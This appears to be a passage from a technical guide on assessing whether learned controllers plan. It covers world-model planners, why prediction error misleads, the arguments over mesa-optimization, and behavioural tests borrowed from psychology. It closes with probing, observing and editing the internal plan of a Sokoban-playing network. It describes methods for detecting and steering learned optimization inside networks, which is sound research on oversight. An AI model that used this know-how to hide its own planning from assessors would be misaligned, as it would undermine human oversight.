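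Several newer systems use less computation for search. *WA-JEPA* (2026) refines a single proposed plan and needs 1.9–5.6% of LeWM's computation for planning. *LeWAM* (2026) improves its plans with five gradient steps on the predicted cost. On Push-T it reached 94.7% of goals that were 25 steps away, compared with 68.7% for LeWM with CEM. For goals 100 steps away, the figures were 43.3% and 2.7%. The two systems also have different models, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the better search.

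### Scoring the last predicted state

LeWM, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC score a plan by the distance between its last predicted features and the features of a goal image, with no stage cost. Using a goal image makes it easy to set a new task, but the distance can be a poor estimate of the work that remains. To move a cup, for example, a gripper may first have to move away from its position in the goal image. The planner can then fail to start, like the controller at the foot of the hill, because the first steps only add cost.

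*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a remedy that adds a second planner with a coarser model. This planner searches over longer stretches of movement and passes its first predicted state to the ordinary planner as a nearer goal. On a real robot arm given a single goal image, V-JEPA 2-AC alone never completed a pick-and-place task. With the second planner, it succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box.

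MuZero and TD-MPC2 (2024), a planner for simulated robots, use a learned value function as the terminal cost. The value function is a network that estimates the total future reward from a state. Training adjusts it until its estimate for one state matches the next reward plus its estimate for the following state. The vehicle's lowest possible future cost, 0.809x², satisfies the same condition. From x = 1, the best action costs ½(1² + 0.618²) = 0.691 and leads to x = 0.382, where the remaining cost is 0.118. The two costs add up to 0.809.

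*Cosmos Policy* (2026) uses predicted values to control a real two-armed robot. The system proposes eight action sequences, predicts the resulting states and picks the sequence with the best predicted value. Learning values requires rewards or some record of success, which planning toward a goal image does not require.

A plan can fail because of the predictor or the terminal cost. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, separated the two for LeWM on Cube by running every candidate plan in a simulator. The plan with the lowest predicted cost worked in 29% of 48 cases. When they computed the same cost from the images the plans actually produced, the lowest-cost plan worked in 50%, and choosing by true physical error gave 54%. In this test, wrong predictions did much more harm than the feature distance used as the cost.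 Min and colleagues, also working on Cube, found instead that the distance was weak. In all five types of model, it hardly ranked plans by their physical error, even when computed from features of the real outcomes. The two teams used different starting states and candidate plans, so an assessor would have to repeat the test on the task at hand.

### Which systems search when they act

Dreamer (2020) and its successors use their model during training to generate imagined experience from which a policy learns. Afterwards the policy chooses each action directly, using part of the model to summarise what it has observed but not comparing possible futures. PlaNet (2019), an earlier system with a similar model, searched before every action.

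| System | What the model predicts | Search when it acts | What scores a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS (2018) | physical state | CEM | rewards up to the horizon |
| PlaNet (2019) | features and rewards | CEM | rewards up to the horizon |
| MuZero (2020) | rewards, values and likely moves | tree search | rewards and a learned value |
| Dreamer (2020) | features and rewards | none | nothing, as there is no plan |
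| TD-MPC2 (2024) | features, rewards and values | MPPI | rewards and a learned value |
| DINO-WM (2024) | features | CEM | distance to the goal's features |
| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | features | CEM | distance to the goal's features |
| LeWM (2026) | features | CEM | distance to the goal's features |

The same trained system can fall on either side of this line. Qiu and colleagues tested INTACT, a 2026 system that can act with or without search. On the easiest of their difficult Cube starts, it succeeded 99.3% of the time without search, 78.7% when it combined its policy with CEM search, and 20.0% with CEM alone. When they moved the cube furthest from its usual positions, all three modes succeeded in about 10% of trials or fewer. An assessor therefore needs to know which mode the operator will use, and should not assume that search improves the result.

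### A result on a real robot

*V-JEPA 2* reports pick-and-place results for a Franka arm in a laboratory that did not appear in the training data. The planner had a horizon of one action, which could move the gripper up to about 13 cm. For each action, CEM ran ten rounds of 800 samples, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The arm succeeded in eight of ten trials with a cup and five of ten with a box.

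People supplied three images for every trial: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The controller took four actions towards the first image, ten towards the second and four towards the third, so each trial needed nearly five minutes of computation. The search only had to find the next movement towards the current image, and the people who chose the images had already worked out the order of the steps. The team ran the same test with Cosmos, a video-generating model, which needed four minutes per action even with a tenth of the samples and never completed the task.

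In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 8 billion parameters to plan pick-and-place on a real robot arm. The planner required only a single goal image, which is less guidance than earlier work required.

### Why low prediction error is not enough

Developers usually judge a model by its prediction error on recordings held out of training. Those recordings show what followed the one action taken in each state. A planner has to compare many actions from the same state, and it only needs to find a good one.

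Suppose three plans would leave the vehicle 1.0, 1.4 and 4.0 metres from a target at position 0. Three models predict where each plan ends, and the planner picks the plan that is predicted to end nearest the target.

| | True position | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Plan 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Plan 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean squared error | | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.69 |
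| Plan chosen | | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With Model A, the search picks the right plan even though every prediction is a metre off, because an error that all plans share often cancels out when they are compared. Model B has by far the smallest error, but the search picks the wrong plan with it. A shared error can still lead to the wrong plan if it is large enough to carry the predictions past the target, as it does in Model C.

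Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, looked for this effect in DINO-WM and LeWM. For each starting state, they took 128 candidate plans from the end of a CEM search and ran each one in a simulator. They then trained the models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the models clearly chose better plans in only 7. In one Cube experiment, the error fell by 23% and the model changed its choice in 80% of states, but 13% of the choices improved and 16% got worse.

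What mattered more was how often a model put two plans in the right order. Across the 18 combinations, improvement in this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with improvement in the chosen plans, compared with 0.46 for the reduction in prediction error. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the cases in the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

You and colleagues give a short proof of what would guarantee a good choice. Let D be a plan's true cost, D̂ its predicted cost and g the largest gap between the two over all candidates. If the planner picks û and the best plan is u*, then

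D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

The middle step holds because the planner picked the plan with the lowest predicted cost. With distance as the cost, Model B has a gap of 0.3, so its chosen plan can be at most 0.6 metres worse than the best one, and is 0.4 metres worse. Model A has a gap of 1 and loses nothing, so the authors go too far when they conclude that a small gap is the only proper objective for control. Lu and colleagues prove a version of the bound that first shifts and rescales the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible, which leaves Model A with a gap of zero.

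Held-out error cannot bound g, because the search tries actions that lead away from the recorded data. You et al. found almost no relation between held-out error and success in their own runs, with a rank correlation of 0.024. Accuracy on the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. In one training run, the version with the lowest held-out error succeeded 90% of the time, while another version succeeded 98% of the time. But choosing models by accuracy on planner-reached states worked no better than choosing them by measured success.

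Qiu and colleagues also found prediction error misleading on Cube. Their LeWM had the lowest error of five variants and succeeded least often, while the full AD-WM had the highest error and reached 52.0% success. Each variant measures error in its own features, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. Accuracy in ranking all 300 candidates did not track success either. Whether the 30 candidates the model ranked highest included a nearly optimal one predicted success better. This fits the findings of Lu and colleagues, whose candidates came from the end of a search and were mostly good already. CEM discards the bad plans early, so misjudging their order does little harm.

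It is less clear which errors a developer should fix. Min and colleagues split prediction error into a part shared by all candidate action sequences and a part specific to each one. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the action-specific part ranked the plans better, although it left more total error. But in a separate test with LeWM, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also trained models with objectives meant to reduce the action-specific error, but could not confirm that this raised closed-loop success.

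Two models with similar prediction error can differ in how useful they are for planning. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) compared models with similar error five steps ahead. Their closed-loop success differed on two tasks, differed slightly on a third and was the same on a fourth.

Lu and colleagues reduced bad choices without retraining by combining three separately trained versions of a model. They put the three versions' scores for each plan on a common scale, averaged them and penalised plans on which the versions disagreed. The success rate on Push-T rose from 89.6% to 92.0%. A single version given three times as many samples reached only 89.3%, so the gain did not come from extra computation.

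The strongest evidence that prediction error is related to planning success comes from Zholus and colleagues. They trained models of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and found that error over several predicted steps correlated strongly with planning success. Their models share one encoder, so the errors are directly comparable. The studies that found a weak relation mostly compared models of similar size and accuracy. Prediction error can therefore help a developer decide how large a model to train, but it is a poor way to choose between two finished models with similar errors. To compare those, an assessor can carry out the planner's best candidate plans from the same starting state and check whether the model ranked them correctly, as long as a simulator can return to that state exactly. This is rarely possible on a physical robot, so the assessor has to run repeated closed-loop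 trials instead.

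## Testing from behaviour whether a controller plans

The search in LeWM and MuZero is written in their code. A network may also learn to search during training, but its code shows only layers of arithmetic. An assessor can still consider whether the training favoured search and run experiments on the network's behaviour.

### When to suspect that training has produced search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits, and the environment comes in N versions that each need a completely different policy. If training tunes a separate response to each version, each response gets only P/N bits. Training can instead build a network that does x bits of optimisation itself on whichever version it meets. If building such a network costs f(x) bits, each version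 gets a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x.

The paper assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest, and leaves f open. With P = 100 and f(x) = x², the results are:

| Versions N | Total without search | Best x | Total with best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The contribution of search to performance rises from almost nothing with one version of the task to all of it with twenty. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One clearly favours search by assuming that a heuristic tuned on one version doesn't help with others, when real tasks usually share features that make it useful across versions.

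They also argue that training tends to favour compact policies, and that a search procedure can be very compact. A general path-finding procedure takes far fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze. Training on a single maze might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze. Search has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

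A third consideration is how much computation the network has when it acts. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, add that memory weakens this pressure, because the network can save intermediate results and continue from them at the next step. If engineers have already supplied a tree search, learning another one improves the network's performance less.

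A reply on the Alignment Forum, *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, rejects the argument from compactness. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights of a network whose size is fixed. The post's example is a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Being short gives a program no advantage in such a network, and every candidate it evaluates uses computation that heuristics could have used. If predicting one move took five serial steps, the network could look at most ten moves ahead, with no steps left for anything else.

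According to the post, training may still produce search in domains with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomised mazes. Hubinger and colleagues concede that training will probably produce tuned heuristics wherever developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it. They add that gradient descent may never reach a search procedure if most of the procedure's parts must be in place before any of them helps.

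By contrast, Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that large agents with memory do learn to optimize. An agent that is unsure which task it faces should weigh the best action for each possible task by how likely that task is. It could approximate this by sampling a few possible worlds and predicting what each action would lead to in each one, which resembles planning. But the post concedes that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole calculation at once.

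Despite their titles, the two sides agree that search is most likely if the controller constantly meets new situations, if these offer few shortcuts, and if it has memory or several rounds of computation per action. Bush and colleagues found planning in a trained network, which shows that gradient descent can produce it. Whether a particular controller has learned to plan must be tested by experiment.

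### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists have long used outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal anticipates the results of its actions. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the animal to press two levers, each of which delivers a different flavour of pellet.
2. Away from the levers, make one flavour unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness.
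3. Return the animal to the levers, deliver no pellets, and record which lever it presses.

An animal that predicts which pellet each lever delivers will avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour. A habit learner, which stores only how much reward each action has brought in the past, will press both levers as before. The experimenter withholds the pellets during the test so that a habit learner can't discover the change by tasting them. The second lever shows whether the animal has merely lost its appetite, in which case it would press both levers less.

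To test a trained network, the assessor freezes its weights, then changes the value of an outcome by changing the network's stated goal or giving it an experience it can remember. The assessor records the network's first choice after the change. Animals often pass this test early in training but fail it after long training, so a developer who keeps training a controller should repeat it.

A controller can pass a behavioural test for planning without searching. For example, it can store how often each later state has followed each action, a record called a successor representation. Multiplying these frequencies by the states' new values updates every action's score without simulating any path. A network trained on many different goals may also have learned a direct response to each.

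### Changing what an action leads to

The next test changes a transition far from the choice. Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads to a room whose door opens onto a prize worth 10, and the right branch leads to a room whose door opens onto a prize worth 6. After training, the assessor swaps what lies behind the doors, places the controller in each room so it can observe the change, and returns it to the fork. A planner with an updated model should turn right at once, whereas a habit learner has to walk the route again because it corrects its values one state at a time, working backwards from the prize.

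The table compares this with a devaluation test in which the better prize becomes worthless.

| Controller | First choice after the better prize drops to 0 | First choice after the doors swap |
|---|---|---|
| habit learner | left | left |
| successor representation | right | left |
| planner with an updated model | right | right |

The successor representation fails when the doors swap because its record for the left branch still lists the old prize. The transition test is therefore the harder one to pass without a model, but a network may still pass if the doors swapped often during training, since it may have learned that a swap means turning right. A controller could also pass by revising its stored values from imagined experience between seeing the change and returning to the fork. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a network that does this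 in its internal activity. Such a controller has a model but need not search it at the fork, so the assessor should keep the delay short.

Failure doesn't rule out planning either. LeWM's model is fixed after training, so the controller would keep planning for the old doors. A controller that scores the end of each plan with a learned value function can fail the devaluation test if the change lies beyond the planning horizon. Before counting a failure against planning, an assessor should check that the controller could have taken the change into account.

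### Allowing more computation before acting

A controller that searches should often choose better if it can search for longer. To test this, the assessor presents the same situations repeatedly, varies only the number of rounds of computation before the first action, and measures success. The environment must not change during these rounds. A recurrent network can run extra rounds without any change to its weights because it carries its internal activity from one step to the next. The network that Bush and colleagues studied solves more puzzles when given extra time.

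Extra rounds of computation can also help a network that doesn't compare plans, for example by letting it estimate more accurately where things are. Tests can check for this by including problems that are just as hard to perceive but need only one move. If extra rounds help as much on those as on problems that need many moves, better perception is the more likely explanation.

If a controller does not improve with more time, that is weak evidence against search. The vehicle's planner finds its best plan by solving two equations, and more time would not change the answer. Extra time would not improve the stored formula that produces the same actions either, so this test cannot distinguish the planner from the formula.

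### The two-step task

Many studies of human decision-making use the two-step task because it gives an informative choice on every trial, whereas devaluation gives only one per change. In the original version, a person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In that state, the person makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

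The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b*, which A rarely leads to, and receives a reward. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was just followed by a reward. A planner instead becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to *b*, which now looks better.

To put numbers on this, suppose every value starts at 0.5, each state offers a single action, and each learner moves the relevant value halfway towards the outcome, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. A reward in *b* raises the value of *b* to 0.75. The planner then scores A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The habit learner raises A itself to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. The four possible results of choosing A are:

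| State reached | Reward | Habit learner's values (A, B) | Habit learner's next choice | Planner's values (A, B) | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (common) | yes | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| *b* (rare) | yes | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| *a* (common) | no | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| *b* (rare) | no | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

Real choices are noisy, so researchers compare how often a subject repeats the first choice after each kind of trial. A habit learner's repeat rate depends only on whether the trial was rewarded. A reward makes a planner more likely to repeat the choice if the transition was common, but less likely if it was rare.

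Planning brings almost no advantage in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials, a habit learner on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning brings no advantage in this task. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with 80% common transitions, one action in each second-step state, and reward probabilities of 80% and 20% that swap between those states every 50 trials. There the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%. A developer who wants to know whether training produces planning needs a task like this one, where planning earns more reward.

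### A network that showed the planner's pattern

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on series of related tasks. At each step the network received its observation, its previous action and the reward that action earned. The training was model-free, meaning it adjusted the weights according to reward without building an explicit model of the environment. The researchers then froze the weights. On new problems with two options of unknown value, the network tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms written for such problems. Because the weights were fixed, this learning could only take place in the network's internal activity.

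*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a network that was trained with a method that builds habits, yet chose like a planner on the two-step task. A natural interpretation is that the network had learned a model of the transitions and was searching it.

### How simpler strategies produce the same pattern

Three years earlier, Akam and colleagues had shown that controllers with no lookahead can produce this pattern. One of their simulated controllers learns a fixed rule with four entries:

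- after a reward in *a*, choose A
- after a reward in *b*, choose B
- after no reward in *a*, choose B
- after no reward in *b*, choose A

This rule gives the same next choice as the planner in every row of the table above. But it uses only the latest trial, while a planner's values also depend on many earlier ones. An analysis of how choices depend on events several trials back can therefore distinguish the rule from a planner.

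Another of their controllers, the "latent-state" controller, is much harder to tell from a planner. It estimates which of the two second states is currently better and has a fixed response for each possibility. If it starts undecided in the 80/20 version, one reward in *a* raises its estimated probability that *a* is better from 50% to 80%. It uses evidence from many trials, earns about as much as the planner and passes the analysis of earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could separate the two only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits. They had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a person typically does about 200 trials. Assessors of artificial controllers can usually run as many trials as they like.

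Even an ordinary habit learner can seem to plan in the 80/20 version. It tends to choose the better action when its stored values already strongly favour that action, and the better action more often produces a common transition with a reward. When the learner repeats the choice, it seems to be responding to the transition, although it already preferred that action before the trial. Researchers can remove this false sign of planning by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one at the time.

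The test can also miss a real planner. If a planner revises its transition estimates sharply after every trial, it may predict after one rare move from A to *b* that A will lead to *b* again. A reward at *b* will then make it repeat A, as a habit learner would.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the two-stage task and fitted several kinds of model to the networks' choices. The planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model's trial-by-trial predictions were consistent with the networks' choice probabilities. Further training brought the networks' internal activity closer to the latent-state strategy. The networks differed from those of 2018, but the setup was similar enough that the planner-like pattern in the earlier result is poor evidence of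 search.

A better version of the task occasionally reverses the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b*. After a reward in *a*, the controller should then choose B, so the four-entry rule gives the wrong answer. Akam and colleagues suggested this change, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that uses it. The latent-state strategy is still possible, but it has to track four situations instead of two, one for each combination of which state is better and which action usually leads there.

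A network with enough training on reversals could learn a response to each of the four. A network trained without reversals may fail simply because nothing in its training required it to track transitions. An assessor can avoid both problems by training the network on many kinds of transition change and testing it on combinations left out of training.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

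The theorem of Richens and colleagues starts from what an agent can achieve in environments with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, and can include alternatives. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable.

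Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.7, such as the common one in the two-step task, the largest possible error is:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
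| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the proof, the assessor offers the agent bets. Suppose the agent will try action A ten times, and its first move must signal which of two goals it will pursue, either that at most r of the tries lead to *a* or that more than r do. The assessor repeats this choice for every r from 0 to 10. If the probability P that A leads to *a* is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%, so the best possible agent bets on "more than r" up to r = 6 and switches to "at most r" at r = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7 for P.

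An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse bet as long as that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. This allows mistakes at r = 6 and r = 7 but not at r = 5 or r = 8, so the agent can switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. More tries make the estimate more precise, which is why the bound tightens with depth.

The method yields no information at depth one, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better for agents that optimise only for the next state. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to lead to *a*, and it makes the same choice whether that action works 70% or 99% of the time.

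The requirement that the agent do fairly well on every goal is strict, so the researchers also tested agents that don't meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth. The average error of the recovered model still fell as depth n increased, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that far fewer goals are enough, because each needs to offer only two alternatives. For agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

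The recovered model can still be inaccurate for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1%, a depth of 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability. A controller can therefore be highly competent and have learned almost nothing about a rare accident.

### Why containing a model does not prove search

A policy can encode a model that the agent never uses to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In the bets above, an agent could answer all eleven questions from a table with eleven entries: "more than r" for r from 0 to 6, and "at most r" for r from 7 to 10. An assessor would recover the probability 0.7 from this table, although the agent only looks up answers. The information got into the table during training, and the assessor's algorithm turned it into a model.

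The rest of the task needs no planning either. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points out that an agent can make an informed first choice, then move at random, and still do as well as possible on the goals used in the paper's proof. These goals have no deadline, so random movement eventually produces all the required tries. The paper suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly.

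The theorem doesn't detect every planner. An agent can have a good model but search it badly, and it may then fail too often for the method to recover the model.

The method is more informative about planning when the assessor also changes a transition probability. Suppose A's chance of leading to *a* falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the agent sees enough tries to notice. If it works out its bets from an updated model, it should immediately begin switching at r = 3 instead of r = 7, while an agent using the eleven-entry table will still switch at 7. A network could also have stored a separate table for each probability it encountered in training, so the new probability should be one that was absent from training.

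## Looking inside a network for a plan

When behavioural tests don't show whether a network plans, an investigator who has its weights can look for a plan inside it. Bush and colleagues developed a procedure for this and tried it on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Other researchers have used similar methods on a chess network and language models, with more mixed results.

### Probe, observe, intervene

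Bush and colleagues count a controller as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their procedure looks for evidence of all three:

1. Probe: list the concepts that a plan in this environment would need, and train probes to read them from the network's activity.
2. Observe: use the probes to display the plan while the network computes, and check whether it grows, changes and improves.
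3. Intervene: alter the activity so that the probes read a different plan, and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

Probing alone can't show that a network plans, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. A probe might also predict the future moves of a network that always walks in circles, even though that network has no plan that it could improve. Only the intervention tests whether the plan affects the actions.

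### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible. The player therefore has to work out in advance which box goes to which target, and in what order.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. It has no search code, and its training was model-free. Each of its three layers keeps a grid of positions that matches the board, with 32 numbers at every position. In each round of computation, a layer updates the numbers at each position using those at that position and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move, so it has memory that could store a plan.

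### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan square by square, and chose two concepts that apply to each square. The first is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right, and never, which means the event does not happen in the rest of the level. The researchers could fill in the correct values only after the network had finished the level.

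Each probe took only the 32 numbers at one position as input and had 160 weights, 32 for each value, so it could do little to work out a route by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse. Adding the neighbouring positions to the input hardly improved the probes trained on the network's activity, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

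When the researchers drew the readings as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target.

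These are individual examples, so the evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than the probe evidence that it stores them. A measurement across 1,000 levels supports the examples. The researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probe readings became steadily better at predicting what the player did afterwards.

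### Changing the plan

A probe scores each value by multiplying the numbers at a position by that value's weights and adding the results, then outputs the value with the highest score. To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added a value's weights to the network's numbers.

Suppose each position has two numbers instead of 32, and the numbers at the box's square are (1, 2). If the probe's weights are (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 1.5) for "down", the scores are 2 and 3, so the probe outputs "down". Adding the weights for "right" to the numbers changes them to (3, 2) and the scores to 6 and 3, so the probe now outputs "right". This change in output follows from the arithmetic, but whether the player then pushes the box right depends on whether the rest of the network uses the same numbers as the probe.

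The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the network solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the choice was between routes for the player, and in another 200 it was between routes for a box. Each set was made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. As a control, the researchers made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

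| Layer edited | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked better than random weights in all six cases, but random weights still succeeded about 30% of the time in five of them. The 56.2% in the first row is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem without this control.

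Bush and colleagues used simple levels they had designed. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on difficult standard levels. Their edit changed the network's activity only as much as the new reading required. Editing the box plan changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Part of the gap arose because the network did not make pushes that would obviously trap a box.

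Editing the player's planned route worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count, even though the probe for that route predicted the player's movements fairly well. The network apparently acts mainly on its plan for the boxes. An investigator who had only used probes would have given both plans similar weight.

### Extra time and pacing

In the 2024 study, six extra steps of computation at the start raised DRC's success rate by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels with long solutions benefited most. The network solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

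The network also makes time for itself. The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs 0.1 points of reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and give several reasons to think that it serves planning:

- Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete.
- The plan is worse than usual when a circle starts, and it improves about 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable moments outside them.
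- Six steps of extra computation at the start remove about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. It then replaced many of its circles with standing still, and the total number of steps it spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. A few circles are probably accidents, but the training seems to have rewarded the rest.

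### How the network builds its plan

The 2024 study did not settle whether DRC searches, which would require comparing several plans. The researchers found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and the time it needed did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would have examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan without comparing it with others.

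A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's numbers directly instead of training probes. Each of the three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers found that 59 of them represent future movements, and called these path channels. One, for example, is high at each square from which the player will push a box to the right. Of the other 37, some show where the targets and boxes are, some represent the next action, and 21 have no function that the researchers could identify.

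To test this classification, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3%.

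The weights that connect the channels, called kernels, build the plan. Some kernels mark the first squares of a route next to each box and each target. Others extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and the same kernels pass these values back along the route, which erases it.

In a simplified version, a single channel stands for "push right" along a corridor. In each round, a square becomes negative if it or a neighbour is negative. Otherwise, it becomes positive if it or a neighbour is positive. One corridor has six squares and leads from a box to a target. Another has three squares and ends at a wall, which counts as a negative neighbour.

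| Round | Corridor to the target | Corridor to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + 0 0 0 0 + | + 0 0 |
| 1 | + + 0 0 + + | + + − |
| 2 | + + + + + + | + − − |
| 3 | + + + + + + | − − − |

The route to the target is complete after two rounds because it grows from both ends. It would have taken five if it had grown only from the box. The route to the wall looks just as good at first but is gone after three rounds. The real network uses graded values, separate channels for each direction and additional kernels for turning corners. The turning kernels are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

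When two routes for the same box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. The researchers built a level in which going down and then right was as good as going right and then down. Normally one route quickly eliminated the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers control the network more reliably. Editing the channels for the player's movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe, which had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied its route-extending kernels by 1.4. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they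 had trained from different random starting points.

DRC generates several candidate routes and keeps one, which is most of what search requires. Its scoring is less conventional, because a route's strength does not measure its length or the reward it will bring. The network usually keeps short routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer rounds. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes, which a planner that counted steps would not have done. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, though whether a process like this makes it an agent is a separate question.

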